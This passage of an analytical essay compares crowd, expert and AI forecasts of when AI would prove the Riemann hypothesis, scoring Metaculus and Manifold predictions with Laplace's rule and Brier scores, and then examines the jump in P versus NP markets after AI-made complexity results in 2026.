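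This is a conditional statement rather than a forecast, since it gives no date for such an AI. It suggests that Sutherland expected the proof to require an AI far more capable than the models of 2024. The condition came true within about two years, at least for an AI working with an expert, but the claim about jobs is still unsettled. Sutherland was one of the first people to check the proof.

### What the crowds expected

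Metaculus users forecast when several famous problems would be resolved. casens (2021), in *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, asked about the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In July 2025, the median forecast was August 2042 for that conjecture, April 2044 for the Riemann hypothesis (65 forecasters), and July 2055 for the Collatz conjecture (76 forecasters). The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

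The forecasters did not base these dates on the problems' ages. The Collatz conjecture dates from 1937, 78 years after the Riemann hypothesis, so Laplace's rule gives it almost twice the yearly chance of being solved. Yet they expected it to remain unsolved for 11 years longer.

Their Riemann forecast also allowed for a much earlier proof than the median suggests. They gave a 25% chance that a proof would come before June 2030 and a 25% chance that it would come after February 2075. That works out at about 6% a year until 2030, 3% a year from then until 2044, and 2% a year after that. If they had expected AI to keep improving, the yearly chance should have risen. A falling chance makes more sense if they were unsure whether AI would help at all, and thought that it would either prove the hypothesis fairly soon or leave the problem as hard as before.

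The median then barely moved for a year. According to Mowshowitz, it was still in the 2040s in July 2026, two months after OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Days before Alpöge's announcement, it stood at 2035. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

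Traders on Manifold expected a result a little sooner. In June 2026 Coinrithm, a website that lists market prices, showed a 41.9% chance that an AI program would settle the hypothesis before 2035. If Alpöge's guidance doesn't disqualify the proof, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.34. Laplace's rule gives about a 5% chance that anyone, human or AI, would settle it in the same period, which would score 0.91.

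The table converts these forecasts into yearly chances, on the simplifying assumption that the chance stays the same every year.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | End of 2025 | 0.6% |
| Half-life of 117 years (Bergal) | 2020 | 0.6% |
| Metaculus, median April 2044 | July 2025 | 3.6% |
| Manifold, 41.9% before 2035 | June 2026 | 6% |
| Metaculus, median 2035 | November 2026 | 8% |

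By July 2025 the Metaculus crowd's forecast already implied a yearly chance of proof six times the age-based rate, and by November 2026 about 13 times. The crowd still expected a proof much too late. For its July 2025 median to fall in November 2026, it would have needed to put the yearly chance at about 40%.

This may be partly because forecasters had no test score to go by and little evidence of the problem's difficulty except its reputation, which came largely from its age. So people who started from the pace of AI could still arrive at a late date because the problem was old.

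Forecasters did much better at predicting whether the hypothesis would be proved or disproved. In December 2024, 63 of them on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave a 92% chance that it would be proved, if anyone settled it by 2100. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.006.

Traders on a small Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, bet on who would find the proof. When the market had 16 traders, the prices were 75% for no proof, 20% for a collaboration between people and AI, 3% for AI alone and 1.7% for people alone. When it had 20 traders, they were 86% for no proof and 8% for a collaboration. The traders correctly picked collaboration as the most likely source of a proof, but the 75% and 86% prices mean very little, because the market is void if nobody produces a proof in time, and everyone gets their play money back. Someone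 who bought "no proof" could therefore lose play money but never make any.

### A good score on a narrow question

In April 2026, Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* had 38 traders and a price of 3%. The market resolves "no" if another organisation publishes a valid proof first. Anthropic did, so the forecast has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009. But a reader who saw the 3% in April could easily have concluded that the hypothesis would remain unproved through 2026.

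Suppose a trader gave each of three AI companies a 3% chance of being the first to find a proof in 2026, and therefore a 9% chance that one of the three would find it. With the same beliefs, the trader would score 0.0009 on the question about OpenAI and 0.83 on the question about all three.

A market can also look accurate because its deadline is close. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* stood at 1% in December 2025, with the deadline at the end of that month. It would have resolved to yes even if the AI had only written out a proof that a person had found. That forecast was right too, but the proof came less than 11 months after the deadline.

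The 3% may have been higher than the sceptics' own estimates. One commenter on the OpenAI market put the chance below 1 in 100,000 for the year, but thought it wasn't worth tying up play money for that long. At a price of 3%, a "no" share costs 0.97 and returns 1 when the market resolves months later, a profit of about 3%, so even someone certain of the answer has little reason to push the price lower.

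The same commenter was unimpressed by a clip of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, estimating "2-5 years". Another comment was a complaint that Brockman would give this answer to any mathematical question, including ones that nobody can settle. That is a fair objection to forecasting from the pace of AI alone, which requires no knowledge of the problem. Brockman's range was still much closer than the Metaculus median.

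### What October should have changed

The clearest warning that a proof might be near came on October 6, when OpenAI released a proof that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie within 3/8 of the line on which the hypothesis places all of them. The release also ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros. Hardly anyone had believed that Landau–Siegel zeros or zeros farther from the line existed, but mathematicians hadn't been able to exclude either. A forecaster could reasonably have argued in 2025 that a problem this big would yield partial results like these before it was solved.

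There were also reasons not to expect a full proof soon. The October result limits the error in counting the primes up to *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10²⁰, these limits are about 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁰. Progress on the zeros had also been slow. In 1896 mathematicians proved that no zero has a real part of exactly 1, and it took another 130 years to prove that the real parts of all the zeros stay a fixed distance from that value.

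But people did the work in those 130 years. The October result came from a model that could try the next step immediately, and competing companies had models too. Alpöge and Claude started from a method in the release, so the release contributed to the proof as well as being an early sign of it.

Between July and November, the Metaculus median moved from the 2040s to 2035. This implies that the yearly chance of a proof rose from 3–5% to about 8%, so the odds roughly doubled. That was the right adjustment if the news of those months was twice as likely if a proof was less than a year away than if it wasn't. The news included solutions to ten major problems, Navier–Stokes and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A factor of ten seems easier to defend than a factor of two. It would have raised a 4% chance to 29% and put the median around the end of 2028, so a proof in November would still have been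 a surprise.

Häggström reports that Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof, but Häggström's source is someone else's post on X, so it isn't clear whether Tao meant the year as a forecast. The date would fit with his lecture that October, in which he said that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, he names the Riemann hypothesis among the "really hard impossible problems" that undergraduates learn about. If 2050 was his median, he was 24 years too late and more sceptical than the crowd, even though his forecast of AI co-authors had been right to the year.

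Tao's public work that month focused more on understanding the new proofs than on which problems would be solved next. On October 20, Tao invited readers to explore the arguments against Landau–Siegel zeros through an older problem in number theory, using AI to help them understand the arguments (*An experimental AI-math challenge*, 2026).

Scott Aaronson drew a stronger conclusion from the October result. At a dinner on November 19, someone asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls replying that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and pointing to the zeros within 3/8 of the line. He gave no probability and wrote the answer down only after the news, so it deserves limited credit. One of his readers had been much bolder, betting a penny on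 a proof by the end of the following year, though the stake was too small to show how confident either side was.

Claude's estimate was far lower than the crowd's. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an answer in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Laplace's rule gives 0.07% for 40 days, so Claude's figure is close to what the problem's age alone would suggest. The Metaculus median of 2035 implies about 0.9%, which is above Claude's 0.5% threshold. When Claude reviewed its errors afterwards, the biggest was that it hadn't treated the question itself as evidence, since people seldom ask about the next 40 days unless something has happened.

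After the proof, some people suggested that the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström reports that Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepted this but replied that far more efficient AI algorithms might also be "easier than expected" to find. If the problem was easier for AI than its history implied, the age-based estimate was still unsound, because 166 years of human failure was a poor measure of how hard AI would find it.

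### The jump in the P versus NP market

Attention then turned to P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes seconds to check but much longer to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, or P ≠ NP. The question is 55 years old, so Laplace's rule gives it a yearly chance of 1/57, or 1.8%, of being resolved.

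In a real-money market, the implied probability that P versus NP would be solved before 2028, in either direction, rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Laplace's rule can't produce a jump like that, because it ignores progress on related problems. Traders could consider both the Riemann proof and two results from the week of November 23 that bear directly on P versus NP.

One concerns two numbers that can be calculated from an *n*-by-*n* table. The permanent is the sum of all products of *n* entries, with one entry from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products get a minus sign. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so the number of steps grows only like a fixed power of *n*. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, and complexity theorists came to see this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Anthropic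 and then OpenAI proved it on November 23. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that their arguments should also avoid the "natural proofs" barrier, which rules out many of the obvious ways to prove such results.

The next day OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Aaronson had never expected such a result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. On November 25 he wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

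Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP hardly changed. It fell from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the same belief, and rose to 96% after the result about permanents. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who thought after the same refutation that people should put "a little more weight" on P = NP. On November 24 Aaronson wrote "Who the hell knows?" about whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come the next day or in a year.

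The market prices weren't entirely consistent. They implied a 16% chance of a verified solution in the last 37 days of 2026. Mowshowitz considered that too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. A 16% chance before 2027 and a 50% chance before 2028 imply a 40% chance during 2027 if the problem is still open when the year begins. If the same were true of 2028, the chance of a solution before 2029 would be 70%. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but thought the earlier 5% had been too low.

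Some traders may have bought on rumour. Basu and Sabin report widespread suspicion that AI companies had unpublished results, and Aaronson was "virtually certain" that they had some in cryptography. The writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out the jump, hadn't traded, partly because he doubted that his sources were better than the buyers'. P versus NP was still open in early December. A trader who stayed at 5% will get a Brier score of either 0.0025 or 0.90, while a forecast of 50% will get 0.25 either way.
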